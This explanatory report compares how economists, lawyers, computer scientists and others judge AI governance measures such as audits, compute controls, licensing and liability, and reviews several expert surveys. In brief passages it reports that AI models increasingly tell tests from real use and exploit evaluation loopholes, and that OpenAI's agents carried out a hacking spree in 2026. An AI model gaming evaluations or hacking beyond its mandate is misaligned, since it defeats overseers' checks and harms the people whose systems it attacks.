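# How research disciplines differ in their assessments of AI governance and safety interventions

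## The policies, the fields and what it means to rate a policy as effective

AI governance consists of the laws, rules, standards and company practices that aim to reduce harm from artificial intelligence. Each such measure is an intervention. Economists, computer scientists, legal scholars, public health researchers and political scientists all study interventions, and they often judge the same one differently. A limit on computing power may look workable to one specialist, unlawful to another and too expensive to a third. But researchers in the same discipline can share methods without sharing conclusions, and several large surveys find more disagreement within fields than between them.

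US state legislators introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide by a law student and a law professor (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). The bills cover subjects as different as deepfakes, biased decision software and rogue systems. Debate about the most capable models, known as frontier models, keeps returning to four interventions: third-party audits, compute controls, licensing and liability.

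### Four interventions and their legal status at the end of 2026

A third-party audit is an assessment of an AI system or its developer by a body independent of the developer. Illinois became the first American state to require such audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires annual audits from 1 January 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a client note by the law firm Skadden. The audit requirement applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier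 AI* (2026).

The Illinois audit checks compliance. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists it alongside requirements that a large developer publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, update it every year and issue a report before releasing a new frontier model. A clean result would show that a company met its obligations, but not that its model is safe. In September 2026, California chose instead to regulate who may work as an AI auditor. It bars anyone whose financial or business interests would impair their objectivity, but doesn't require companies to hire an auditor. An audit there can still help a developer reduce its legal liability, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

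Compute controls are rules on the chips or computation used for AI, such as export controls, reporting thresholds, caps or taxes. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which duties apply, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual steps of arithmetic that a computer performs. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

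The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). On 24 August 2026, the EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act, chiefly those on high-risk uses such as recruitment (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

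The United States controls access to compute mainly by restricting chip exports. It bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China and attaches conditions to export licences for some other chips. For example, a rule in the Federal Register limits shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half of what American customers receive. But Chinese companies could still rent American chips in data centres in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export agency, targeted this practice with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026.

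Under that rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that gives companies based in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). That is equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100s, a 2022 chip rated at about 15,800 units. The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips will be diverted (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The rule is "interim final", which means that it binds companies now, but BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may revise it.

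Licensing requires a regulator's permission before an activity can begin. Drug makers need such permission to sell a new medicine, and chip exporters need it to ship their products abroad. In the United States, licensing the development or release of frontier models remains a proposal. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that an independent oversight body license developers of the most capable general-purpose models, but Congress did not enact the proposal. Tam, a lawyer, reports in *United States*, an overview of the emerging rules, that more recent bipartisan bills would require audits, evaluations before deployment and ways of shutting down dangerous systems, but that none has become law. The EU does not license general-purpose models. Providers can release them without prior approval, though the European Commission can intervene against a model.

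Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. It needs no new AI statute where existing law already covers the harm. One example from Curl and Rozenshtein is Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that built its database by copying billions of images from sites such as Facebook. People sued it under Illinois's biometric privacy law and other states' privacy laws, and the case ended in a $50 million settlement. The law is less settled on how far this duty extends when a frontier model acts on its own. California has sued OpenAI over a hacking spree by the company's AI agents in the summer of 2026, according to CyberScoop.

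### What each field asks of a policy

The November chip rule makes a convenient specimen, because each discipline would pick it up by a different end.

Economists usually begin with incentives and costs. If a rule stops Chinese companies from renting American chips in Malaysia, they ask whether those companies train fewer AI models or buy Chinese chips instead, and how much American sellers lose. They compare the rule with some alternative, including no rule at all, and prefer data in which a policy affected some firms but not others. Where no such data exist, they build formal models of how firms would respond.

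A computer scientist is more likely to ask whether the mechanism works and how someone could defeat it. Because the rule adds up computing power across "linked" data centres, they might ask whether an operator can tell who is really using its machines, and whether a customer could stay below the threshold by spreading its work over sites that look unconnected. The relevant evidence is a working test, a measurement or a successful attack.

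Legal scholars ask who has the authority to make a rule, whom it binds, what the regulator must prove and which rights limit it. A court could strike down an export rule even if it stopped all chip diversion. The US Bureau of Industry and Security had earlier advised that its export regulations didn't cover providing computing capacity as a service. It had also supported a bill to widen its powers, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the statute, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

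Public health researchers study how many people a hazard reaches, who suffers most, and how to detect it early. They have long experience of acting on incomplete evidence when delay leads to deaths, and of checking whether a preventive measure does harm of its own. The chip rule gives them little to measure, since BIS (2026) states the rule's purpose as protecting national security. The Illinois Act would be more familiar, because disease surveillance also depends on mandatory reporting. According to Fox 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027*, the Act requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

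Political scientists mainly ask who gains from a policy, who can block it, and whether the state has the capacity and the will to sustain it. They would notice that BIS announced the rule as the work of the Treasury and the National Security Council, wording that WilmerHale takes as a sign of a split within the government. They would also consider the earlier AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Industry and allied governments protested, BIS announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule, and the November rule formally rescinded most of it.

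Most authors fit more than one of these descriptions. Curl and Rozenshtein write as lawyers, but one of their seven factors for designing a policy is the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply. Legal scholars took that idea from economics. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the science for governments. Its chair is a computer scientist, and its senior advisers include the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist Helen Margetts.

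### Five questions inside "does it work?"

Someone who calls a policy effective may mean that it reduces the harm it targets, can be built, can be enforced, will be adopted, or is worth its cost.

Only the first concerns effectiveness in the strict sense, which is how much an intervention reduces a stated harm compared with what would have happened without it. Assessing this requires specifying the harm first. Curl and Rozenshtein sort AI harms into six kinds: misinformation, bias in automated decisions, loss of privacy, economic harm from automation, security threats and psychological harm. An export control might substantially reduce security threats but do nothing about bias, so a rating of export controls "for AI risk" has no clear meaning.

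Technical feasibility is whether anyone can build what a policy requires. Audits that test a model, for example, need tests that work, and these have become harder to run. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. An audit of paperwork avoids this difficulty but reveals less about the model.

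Enforcement depends on legal feasibility, meaning the regulator's powers and the proof it must bring, and on staff and money. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its new powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A company deciding on financial grounds alone whether to break the rules would compare what it stood to gain with the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. The largest first penalty in Illinois is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million, and the EU's ceiling is 3%, but neither would deter such a company much if detection were unlikely.

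Political feasibility concerns whether a policy can be adopted. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. In September 2026 six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia) joined a voluntary White House accord that calls for them to use independent external audits. After the November elections Illinois Governor JB Pritzker urged the incoming Democratic Congress to pass federal requirements that build on state laws without overriding them. It is uncertain whether President Trump would sign such a law (CBS News, *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*).

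Finally, desirability is whether an intervention is worth having given its costs and side effects. Megan Stokes of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade body, told reporters that conflicting state laws would make compliance costly and hurt startups. Her objection is to the patchwork of laws, and the Illinois audit requirement exempts most startups through its revenue threshold. Someone could share her concern and still think the audits reduce harm.

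The first and last questions can have different answers, as an invented example shows. Suppose that, without mandatory audits, there is a 2% chance each year of an AI incident that does $10 billion of damage, which is an expected loss of $200 million a year. If audits cut the chance by a tenth, to 1.8%, they prevent $20 million of expected damage a year. If they also cost developers $30 million a year in fees, staff time and delayed releases, one person can correctly say both that mandatory audits reduce the harm and that they are not worth their cost. If a survey asked only whether audits are "effective", this person might answer yes or no, depending on which question they had in mind.

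### Counterfactuals, priors and value judgements

In the example, audits are worth having if p × r × L is greater than C, where p is the yearly chance of the incident without the law, r is the share of that chance the law removes, L is the loss and C is the cost. People who disagree about whether audits are worth having may disagree about any of these four values.

The tenth, r, depends on a counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the intervention. If the companies in the White House accord would have hired auditors anyway, and those voluntary audits would have brought half the benefit, the law prevents $10 million of damage a year, not $20 million. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so researchers estimate it from firms, places or periods that the law did not affect. The estimate is only as good as their similarity to those the law did affect.

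The 2%, p, is largely a prior, because there is no long record of such incidents. A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before seeing a particular piece of evidence. A person who starts from 5% will find that the same audits prevent $50 million of damage a year and pass easily. New evidence should change both people's estimates, but it may not bring them closer together, even if both interpret it correctly. Suppose one reader gives a 10% chance to the claim that audits prevent serious incidents, and another gives it 60%. A study then reports a result that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, the first reader should move to 25%, and so still think that audits probably don't prevent serious incidents, while the second should move to about 82%.

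A value judgement is a view about what matters and how much, and evidence alone cannot settle it. If the incident kills people, the $10 billion loss, L, already includes a value judgement, because somebody has put a price on a death. If the whole loss is given twice the weight, the audits prevent the equivalent of $40 million a year and are worth having, even though none of the facts have changed. Another value judgement concerns which mistake is worse. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench interventions that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. People who agree on all the probabilities can still disagree about which of these risks a government should take.

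## Expert surveys that rate particular measures

Few surveys have asked experts to rate particular AI interventions. Third-party audits ranked near the top in two and near the bottom in another. These surveys had different panels and asked different questions, and the difference in questions probably explains much of the gap. The researchers mostly classified respondents by employer or by the type of risk they study, rather than by discipline, so the results are only indirect evidence of how economists, lawyers and computer scientists differ.

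### Two surveys of what AI companies should do

In June 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues reported in *New Survey* the views of specialists in the safety and governance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They invited 92 experts, and 51 replied. Respondents rated 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do, using a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" (scored -2) to "strongly agree" (scored 2). The term "AGI labs" covered OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and also Microsoft and Meta because they do similar research.

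On average, 85% of the panel agreed with each statement and under 5% disagreed. Only 16% disagreed with the most contested statement, that labs should not deploy models much more capable than any existing model. Because agreement was so high throughout, the order of the statements is more informative than the level of support.

In the survey, 98% of respondents agreed that "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models", and the statement had the third-highest average score. The statement closest to a compute control, that labs should register training runs above a certain size with the government, ranked 43rd of 50, although respondents still agreed with it on average. Wariness of involving the state doesn't explain this low ranking alone, because a statement that labs should report accidents and near misses to state bodies and to each other ranked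 tenth.

Respondents counted in the 98% figure agreed that a company should hire an auditor, but they could still oppose a law that forces it to. The statement they rated also didn't include any harm that the audit would reduce. The kind of audit also matters. A separate statement recommending third-party audits of a lab's governance structures, which respondents could skip, ranked 31st. The compliance audit that Illinois will require is closer to a governance audit than to a test of a model.

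Schuett and colleagues found that respondents from AGI labs had an average score of 1.54, compared with 1.36 for those from civil society and 1.16 for those from academia. The differences between AGI labs and each of the other two groups were statistically significant, meaning larger than chance would usually produce, but the difference between academia and civil society was not. The sectors did not differ significantly on any single statement.

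People inside the companies were the keenest on constraints for the companies, probably because of how participants were selected. The researchers chose people for their knowledge of AGI safety and governance, and lab employees with that background are often responsible for putting such practices in place. Of the 33 participants who let the researchers publish their names, 11 worked at Google DeepMind, including the safety researchers Rohin Shah and Victoria Krakovna. The result therefore doesn't show what a typical engineer or executive at these companies thinks. The "academia" group also covers more than one discipline, since the named participants include Noah Feldman, a law professor, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist.

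The following year, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked a question closer to effectiveness in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. Their 76 respondents specialised in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination and bias, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. About 41% worked in academia, 39% at non-profits and 8% in industry. Three of the six authors were at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter regulation of AI.

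The experts considered 27 measures that providers of large general-purpose models could take. For each measure, they said how far they agreed that it would effectively reduce each of four risks named in the EU AI Act. They could also answer "I don't know" or say that the measure wasn't technically feasible yet. This table shows, for four of the measures, the share of all 76 experts who somewhat or strongly agreed.

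| Measure | Disruption of critical sectors | Harm to democratic processes | CBRN risks | Bias and discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 91% | 72% | 91% | 70% |
| Third-party audits of models before deployment | 79% | 62% | 87% | 79% |
| Restrictions on a model's capabilities | 72% | 49% | 75% | 33% |
| Registering large training runs in advance | 42% | 32% | 46% | 34% |

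The panel's ratings of capability restrictions depended on which harm was named. Three-quarters thought the restrictions would reduce CBRN risks, but only a third thought they would reduce bias. This difference makes sense because a developer can try to stop a model from giving instructions for making a pathogen, but a recruitment tool that favours men doesn't need any unusual capability. Support for audits varied less, though it was still 25 points lower for harm to democracy than for CBRN risks. An auditor can test before release whether a model helps with weapons, whereas harm to an election depends more on what people do with the model afterwards.

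Registration of training runs was among the four lowest-rated measures for every risk, and came last for CBRN risks. It also rated poorly in 2023. But around a fifth of respondents chose the neutral answer each time, so many of those who didn't agree were undecided rather than opposed. Another reason to expect lukewarm ratings is that registration gives a government notice that a company is about to train a large model, and any reduction in harm depends on what the government does with that information. The result therefore doesn't show what respondents think of compute controls in general. The list covered only steps that providers themselves can take, so it left out export controls, caps and taxes.

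Every respondent rated all four risks, so the 87% support for audits against CBRN risks was measured across the whole panel, most of whom don't specialise in weapons. At least 91% of the experts considered each measure technically feasible, but they did not assess whether a parliament would pass it or a regulator could enforce it.

### Why the RAND panel rated audits so differently

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, reached what looks like the opposite result in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026). In January and February 2025, they surveyed 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see the group's answers and may revise their own. Over three rounds, the panel considered 11 categories of legal and policy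 measures for reducing the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI, such as a major cyberattack, the use of a bioweapon or a loss of human control.

The panel found voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks the most promising categories. It found mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government-imposed restrictions on actors the least promising. Neither licensing nor liability appears by name at either end of the ranking in RAND's summary, although restrictions on actors may well include some forms of licensing. The experts doubted that the federal government would adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years, and they became more sceptical about the feasibility of most categories over the rounds.

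In the 2024 survey, the order was reversed. Its nearest equivalent to RAND's disclosure incentives was bug bounties, payments to outsiders who report flaws. Depending on the risk, between 41% and 64% of the experts thought bug bounties would reduce it. For all four risks, that was well below the figure for audits.

The two panels differed mainly in what they had to assume. Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that the law would require each measure, that companies would carry it out well and that competent regulators would oversee it. They list this assumption among their study's limitations. The RAND panelists had to judge how desirable and feasible each category was in the United States as they knew it, at the start of President Trump's second term.

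An expert's rating of a measure can depend heavily on whether she may assume that it is in place and working. Suppose she believes that mandatory audits would cut the risk of catastrophe by 30% if a competent regulator ran them, and that paying people to disclose flaws would cut it by 5%. If she may assume that both measures are in place and working, she will rate audits far higher. If she must also consider whether they will happen, her rating depends on further estimates. She gives Congress a 10% chance of requiring audits in the next decade, and gives any required audits a 50% chance of being run well enough to do any good. The expected reduction is 30% × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1.5%. Disclosure payments need no new law, and she gives them an 80% chance of being adopted and working, so their expected reduction is 4%. She now ranks disclosure payments above audits, although her estimates of how much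 each would reduce the risk if it worked are the same.

Political feasibility probably isn't the whole explanation, because the RAND panel also had doubts about desirability. Accounts differ on how serious those doubts were. Romanosky and colleagues write that the experts found most categories uncertain on both desirability and feasibility. ThinkTankWeekly's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), a short third-party digest of the report, says the experts rated nearly all categories as desirable but not feasible. It also gives the panel size as 16, which may be the number of experts who finished all three rounds. RAND's own account is the better authority, and if it is right, some panellists thought that mandatory audits might not be worth having even if Congress would pass them. That view is also compatible with the 2024 results, because the 2024 respondents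 were not asked about costs.

The two studies also covered different harms, but this can't explain why they disagree about audits. RAND asked only about catastrophes, which should have helped audits, because in the 2024 survey they received their highest rating for CBRN risks, the most catastrophic of the four. Differences between the panels are harder to rule out. RAND recruited only in the United States, while the earlier researchers aimed for a geographical spread, and American experts may be more sceptical of regulation. Researchers could test whether the instructions caused the disagreement by recruiting one panel, giving one study's instructions to a random half and the other's to the rest, and comparing the answers.

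Events since early 2025 have partly matched the RAND panel's views. State action and voluntary commitments have come before action by Congress, as Romanosky and colleagues thought they might. But Illinois chose mandatory audits, which were at the bottom of the panel's ranking. Its law shows that such audits were politically feasible there by July 2026, but it will be years before anyone can say whether they reduce harm.

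### How large a gap between fields would have to be

The 2024 panel might seem suitable for comparing fields, since it brought together specialists in five areas. The trouble is its size. It included 29 experts in AI safety and 13 in democratic processes. Suppose that about 60% of experts in both fields would support some measure. Small samples from the two fields would still differ by luck, and the usual test asks whether the observed gap is larger than luck would produce 95% of the time. The smallest gap that passes is roughly

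1.96 × √[p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where p is the overall level of support and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. With p at 0.6, p(1 − p) is 0.24. The two fractions, 1/29 and 1/13, add up to about 0.111. Multiplying these gives 0.0267, whose square root is about 0.164, and 1.96 times that is 0.32. A gap between the groups must therefore exceed about 32 percentage points before it can be distinguished from chance.

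If 20 of the 29 safety experts (69%) and 6 of the 13 democracy experts (46%) supported a measure, the 23-point difference could easily be due to chance, though most readers would conclude that the fields disagree. For a 20-point gap to be statistically significant, each group would need about 47 people, and about twice that for a good chance of detecting a true difference of this size. For a 10-point gap, the minimum is about 185 people in each group.

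Testing many measures creates the opposite problem of finding differences that don't exist. Rating 27 measures against four risks gives 108 ratings to compare. Even if two groups held identical views, about five of those comparisons would look significant at the usual 5% level, and someone looking for disagreement between disciplines could cite only those five. The formula also treats each group as a random sample of its field, but the researchers chose their experts by reputation, publications and professional roles, which adds uncertainty that a formula can't measure.

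The 2023 survey has the same limitation, since Schuett and colleagues split 51 people into three sectors. They found no significant difference between sectors on any single statement, but with groups that small they could easily have missed a real one. In both surveys, the lack of a proven difference between groups is weak evidence that the groups agree.

Comparisons between measures are much more reliable than comparisons between fields, because the whole panel rated each measure. For CBRN risks, 87% of the experts favoured audits and 46% favoured registering training runs. That gap is 41 points, and about 14 would have been enough to rule out chance even if the answers had come from two separate groups of 76 people. These surveys are therefore good evidence that their respondents preferred audits to registration, but they provide almost no evidence about which field had the stronger preference.

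Agreement between the surveys is also weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because some of the same people appear in several of them as authors or respondents. Noemi Dreksler co-wrote both the 2023 and the 2024 studies. Elie Alhajjar, one of the three RAND authors, is also an author of the large MIT Delphi study described below, as are Jessica Newman and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who both answered the 2023 survey. People who specialise in AI governance also read each other's work and attend the same meetings, so a new survey of them partly repeats the last one.

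### Rating the risk instead of the measure

The largest of these studies is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran it in late 2025 as a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts. According to the project's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel included professors, government policymakers, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, and risk managers from banks and other large companies.

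The experts estimated how severe the harm from 24 AI risks would be by 2030 under two scenarios, with each expert rating the risks they had expertise in. In "business as usual", governments and organisations continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". A harm counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion.

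Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. With pragmatic mitigations, only five stayed above 10%. The average probability for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, fell from 21.5% to 12%. For cyberattacks and weapons it fell from 21% to 12%, and for competition between developers or states from 16.6% to 7%. The experts' estimates provide both p and r in the earlier formula for the value of audits. For dangerous capabilities, r, the share of the risk removed, is about 44%.

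This is a striking level of confidence in policy, but it is hard to say which policies the experts had in mind. The researchers deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short because they feared that a more specific one, such as a percentage of GDP, would anchor people on numbers whose practical meaning was unclear. They acknowledge that experts may have imagined different packages. For example, one may have pictured licensing and another a set of voluntary standards, and the 44% figure averages over both. The highest risks also had the most room to fall, and Saeri and colleagues say that their design can't separate this effect from a belief that those risks are easier to reduce.

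The definition of catastrophe is similarly open to interpretation. One expert may picture a financial loss of $100 billion and another a million deaths, and the study counts both the same way. Earlier forecasting tournaments with much stricter thresholds, such as 800 million deaths, produced far lower probabilities, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Someone who quotes a survey's figure for "catastrophic risk" without its definition could be off by a factor of a hundred or more.

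The paper reports the answers only in aggregate, so it can't show whether economists and computer scientists expected different benefits from mitigation. The experts' views did vary considerably, however. When the researchers asked all of them to name the three risks that worried them most, no more than 27% chose any single risk.

Saeri and colleagues argue that voluntary action by developers is not enough and suggest regulation, liability, mandatory insurance or transparency requirements, whereas the RAND panel put voluntary standards near the top and mandatory ones near the bottom. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the MIT panel never compared voluntary measures with mandatory ones. It judged who was responsible for each risk, and for nearly all of them it gave high ratings to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The researchers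 inferred the need for binding rules from those ratings and supported it with an economic argument that a developer who slows down for safety bears the burden while everyone else shares the benefit. An expert could accept all of this and still think, as the RAND panel did, that Congress won't act.

### What foreign policy experts and computer scientists said

A survey by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, focused more on political feasibility. CFR asked 350 foreign policy experts to predict how AI and its governance would affect the world order in 2035. *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (Brandt and Segal, 2026) reports that they were pessimistic. More than 80% expected governance to be fragmented, and only 5% thought that regulators, courts and other domestic institutions would keep up with AI. More than 70% said that a serious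 AI accident was the most likely trigger for change. The experts thought that a binding agreement, if there was one, would most likely come from a deal between the United States and China.

These forecasts are about whether governments will act, and are little help in judging what any particular law would achieve. An expert who expects regulators to fall behind might conclude either that licensing is futile or that it is overdue.

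One result does bear on a specific intervention, compute controls. About 46% of the respondents expected that only a few actors would be able to develop frontier AI in 2035, while 54% expected the ability to spread to dozens of states and other groups. Brandt and Segal suggest that the first group expects progress to keep depending on more data and computing power, and that the second expects new methods or chips to make frontier models smaller and cheaper. The effectiveness of compute controls depends heavily on which group is right. If training a dangerous model takes a very large number of advanced chips, a government that controls the chips can influence who trains one. If it takes far fewer, the controls will miss most developers. A comparison between disciplines would not reveal that this single professional community is almost evenly divided on a crux, meaning a question whose answer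 would change someone's mind about a larger one.

Surveys of computer scientists go back further, but they have mostly asked whom respondents trust to govern AI. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. The respondents placed high trust in international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies and low trust in national militaries. A strong majority wanted research institutions to check work for potential harms before publishing it. In 2023, the news outlet Axios asked computer science professors at American universities who should regulate AI, and the most common answer was a new federal agency.

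The professors' preference for a new agency is compatible with the RAND panel's doubts about federal action, because the professors were saying whom they would like in charge. Neither survey of computer scientists shows what they would think of a particular power that such an agency might have, such as licensing models.

### What the surveys leave out

No published survey appears to have asked economists, computer scientists, legal scholars, public health researchers and political scientists to rate audits, compute controls and licensing on a single scale. The 2024 study comes closest because it put audits and one mild form of compute control on the same scale, but its 27 measures did not include licensing, and it grouped specialists by risk rather than by discipline. Liability is missing from the lists of company practices because it is a duty imposed by law, which a company can't adopt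 as a practice.

These studies also include few public health researchers or economists. Surveys of "AI experts" draw on people who already work on AI, which favours computer scientists and governance specialists. An epidemiologist who has spent decades evaluating safety rules may know more than anyone on the panel about how mandatory reporting works, but is unlikely to be invited.

Almost all of the answers also predate the hacking by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The surveys of computer scientists, the two surveys of company practices, the RAND study and the MIT study all finished before 2026. The CFR takeaways mention a summit of June 2026 but don't date the survey, so its respondents may or may not have known about the hacking. The incident could have raised experts' ratings of audits by increasing their estimates of the chance of serious harm, but it could also have lowered those ratings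 by reducing confidence that an audit would catch such behaviour in advance. The older surveys can't show which effect was stronger.

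## Surveys that put the same questions to several fields

The surveys of audits and registration grouped people by employer or by the risk they study. Two more recent projects put identical questions to economists and AI specialists, which allows a more direct comparison of fields. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, took part in both. Both projects found wide disagreement within each profession and mostly small differences between the professions' typical answers. They mainly asked about AI's effects on the economy and society. The only intervention from the debate over frontier models that they asked people to judge was a tax on computing, so they don't show how the fields rate audits or licensing.

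### How the economic survey worked

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 27 technical staff at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers at American think tanks and similar bodies, 38 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate prediction) and 401 members of the American public. Most of the superforecasters had finished in the top 2% in a year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. The rest had done very well on a public forecasting site. The policy results combine the company staff and the policy researchers as "AI experts", so they don't show whether the two groups differed.

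The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average. They began by forecasting economic figures for 2030 and 2050, such as GDP growth and the labour force participation rate (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one). These forecasts reflected all of the respondents' expectations, including those about AI.

Respondents then read descriptions of three levels of AI capability in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and shortens years of research to months or days. Respondents gave each scenario a probability, then made conditional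 forecasts by forecasting the economy again assuming that scenario had come true.

Respondents then estimated what each of six policies would do to growth and participation if the United States adopted it alone. The researchers told them to ignore whether politicians would pass it. Finally, respondents said whether the country should adopt each policy and how likely it was to do so by the end of 2026. The survey therefore measured each policy's effects, desirability and political feasibility separately, but the effects covered only growth and jobs, not any harm from AI.

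Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, but only 147 (3%) finished the survey, and 121 of those met the criteria for inclusion. The economists who took part were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited, and only two of the 69 came from the study's category of well-known economists. The researchers weighted the economists' answers to correct for differences in experience and continent. They did not weight the other groups' answers, so those results may not represent the respondents' professions as a whole.

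On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Yet their median forecast for annual growth to 2030 was 2.5%, hardly above the recent rate of 2.4%. The AI experts and the superforecasters also gave 2.5%. The economists' most common explanation was that new technologies spread slowly, as electricity and personal computers did. Karger and colleagues report similar views in 2025 polls on growth and unemployment by the Clark Center, which regularly questions prominent American economists. Most of its panel agreed that AI would raise productivity but were unsure by how much.

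### Six policies and who supported them

Four of the six policies concern workers. Retraining support would give up to $25,000 a year for training to people who lose jobs in industries at high risk of automation. Extended unemployment insurance would pay these workers 75% of their old salary for up to 18 months. A universal basic income would give every adult citizen $1,000 a month, and a job guarantee would offer work at $15 an hour or more to any adult who wanted it. The "Manhattan Project for AI" would spend about $120 billion a year in federal money to speed up AI development.

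The compute tax would charge an organisation $50 for every megawatt-hour of electricity it used for AI above 100,000 a year. An operator using a million megawatt-hours, a constant draw of about 114 megawatts, would pay $45 million. At the average American electricity price given in the survey, about $133 per megawatt-hour, the tax would raise the cost of electricity above the threshold by more than a third. Consumers would receive the revenue as cheques.

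The table shows the percentage of each group that supported and opposed each policy. The remainder were unsure.

| Policy (support / oppose, %) | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining support | 71.8 / 19.9 | 69.2 / 17.3 | 76.3 / 13.2 | 78.5 / 9.3 |
| Extended unemployment insurance | 62.3 / 17.6 | 55.8 / 15.4 | 63.2 / 13.2 | 64.0 / 15.8 |
| Manhattan Project for AI | 55.8 / 17.0 | 34.6 / 32.7 | 21.1 / 50.0 | 44.6 / 25.1 |
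| Universal basic income | 37.4 / 38.2 | 34.6 / 42.3 | 39.5 / 42.1 | 47.9 / 30.3 |
| Compute tax | 30.5 / 45.9 | 42.3 / 36.5 | 44.7 / 36.8 | 55.2 / 22.8 |
| Job guarantee | 13.7 / 56.8 | 34.6 / 34.6 | 28.9 / 39.5 | 57.1 / 22.3 |

Economists were the only group in which more people opposed the compute tax than supported it. The job guarantee was the only policy that more economists opposed than the compute tax, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the study. In written comments, economists who disliked the tax argued that it would make research and deployment more expensive or push companies to build their data centres abroad. Others thought that companies would avoid it cheaply or that it was too small to matter. Those who saw some benefit pointed out that it would make human labour cheaper relative to AI, which would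 slow automation.

These comments are about investment and jobs because those were the survey's subjects. Its description of the tax did not mention dangerous models, and an economist who rejected the tax as a way of sending cheques to consumers might still favour an export control or a compute threshold. The 45.9% figure is therefore weak evidence of what economists think of compute controls as a safety measure.

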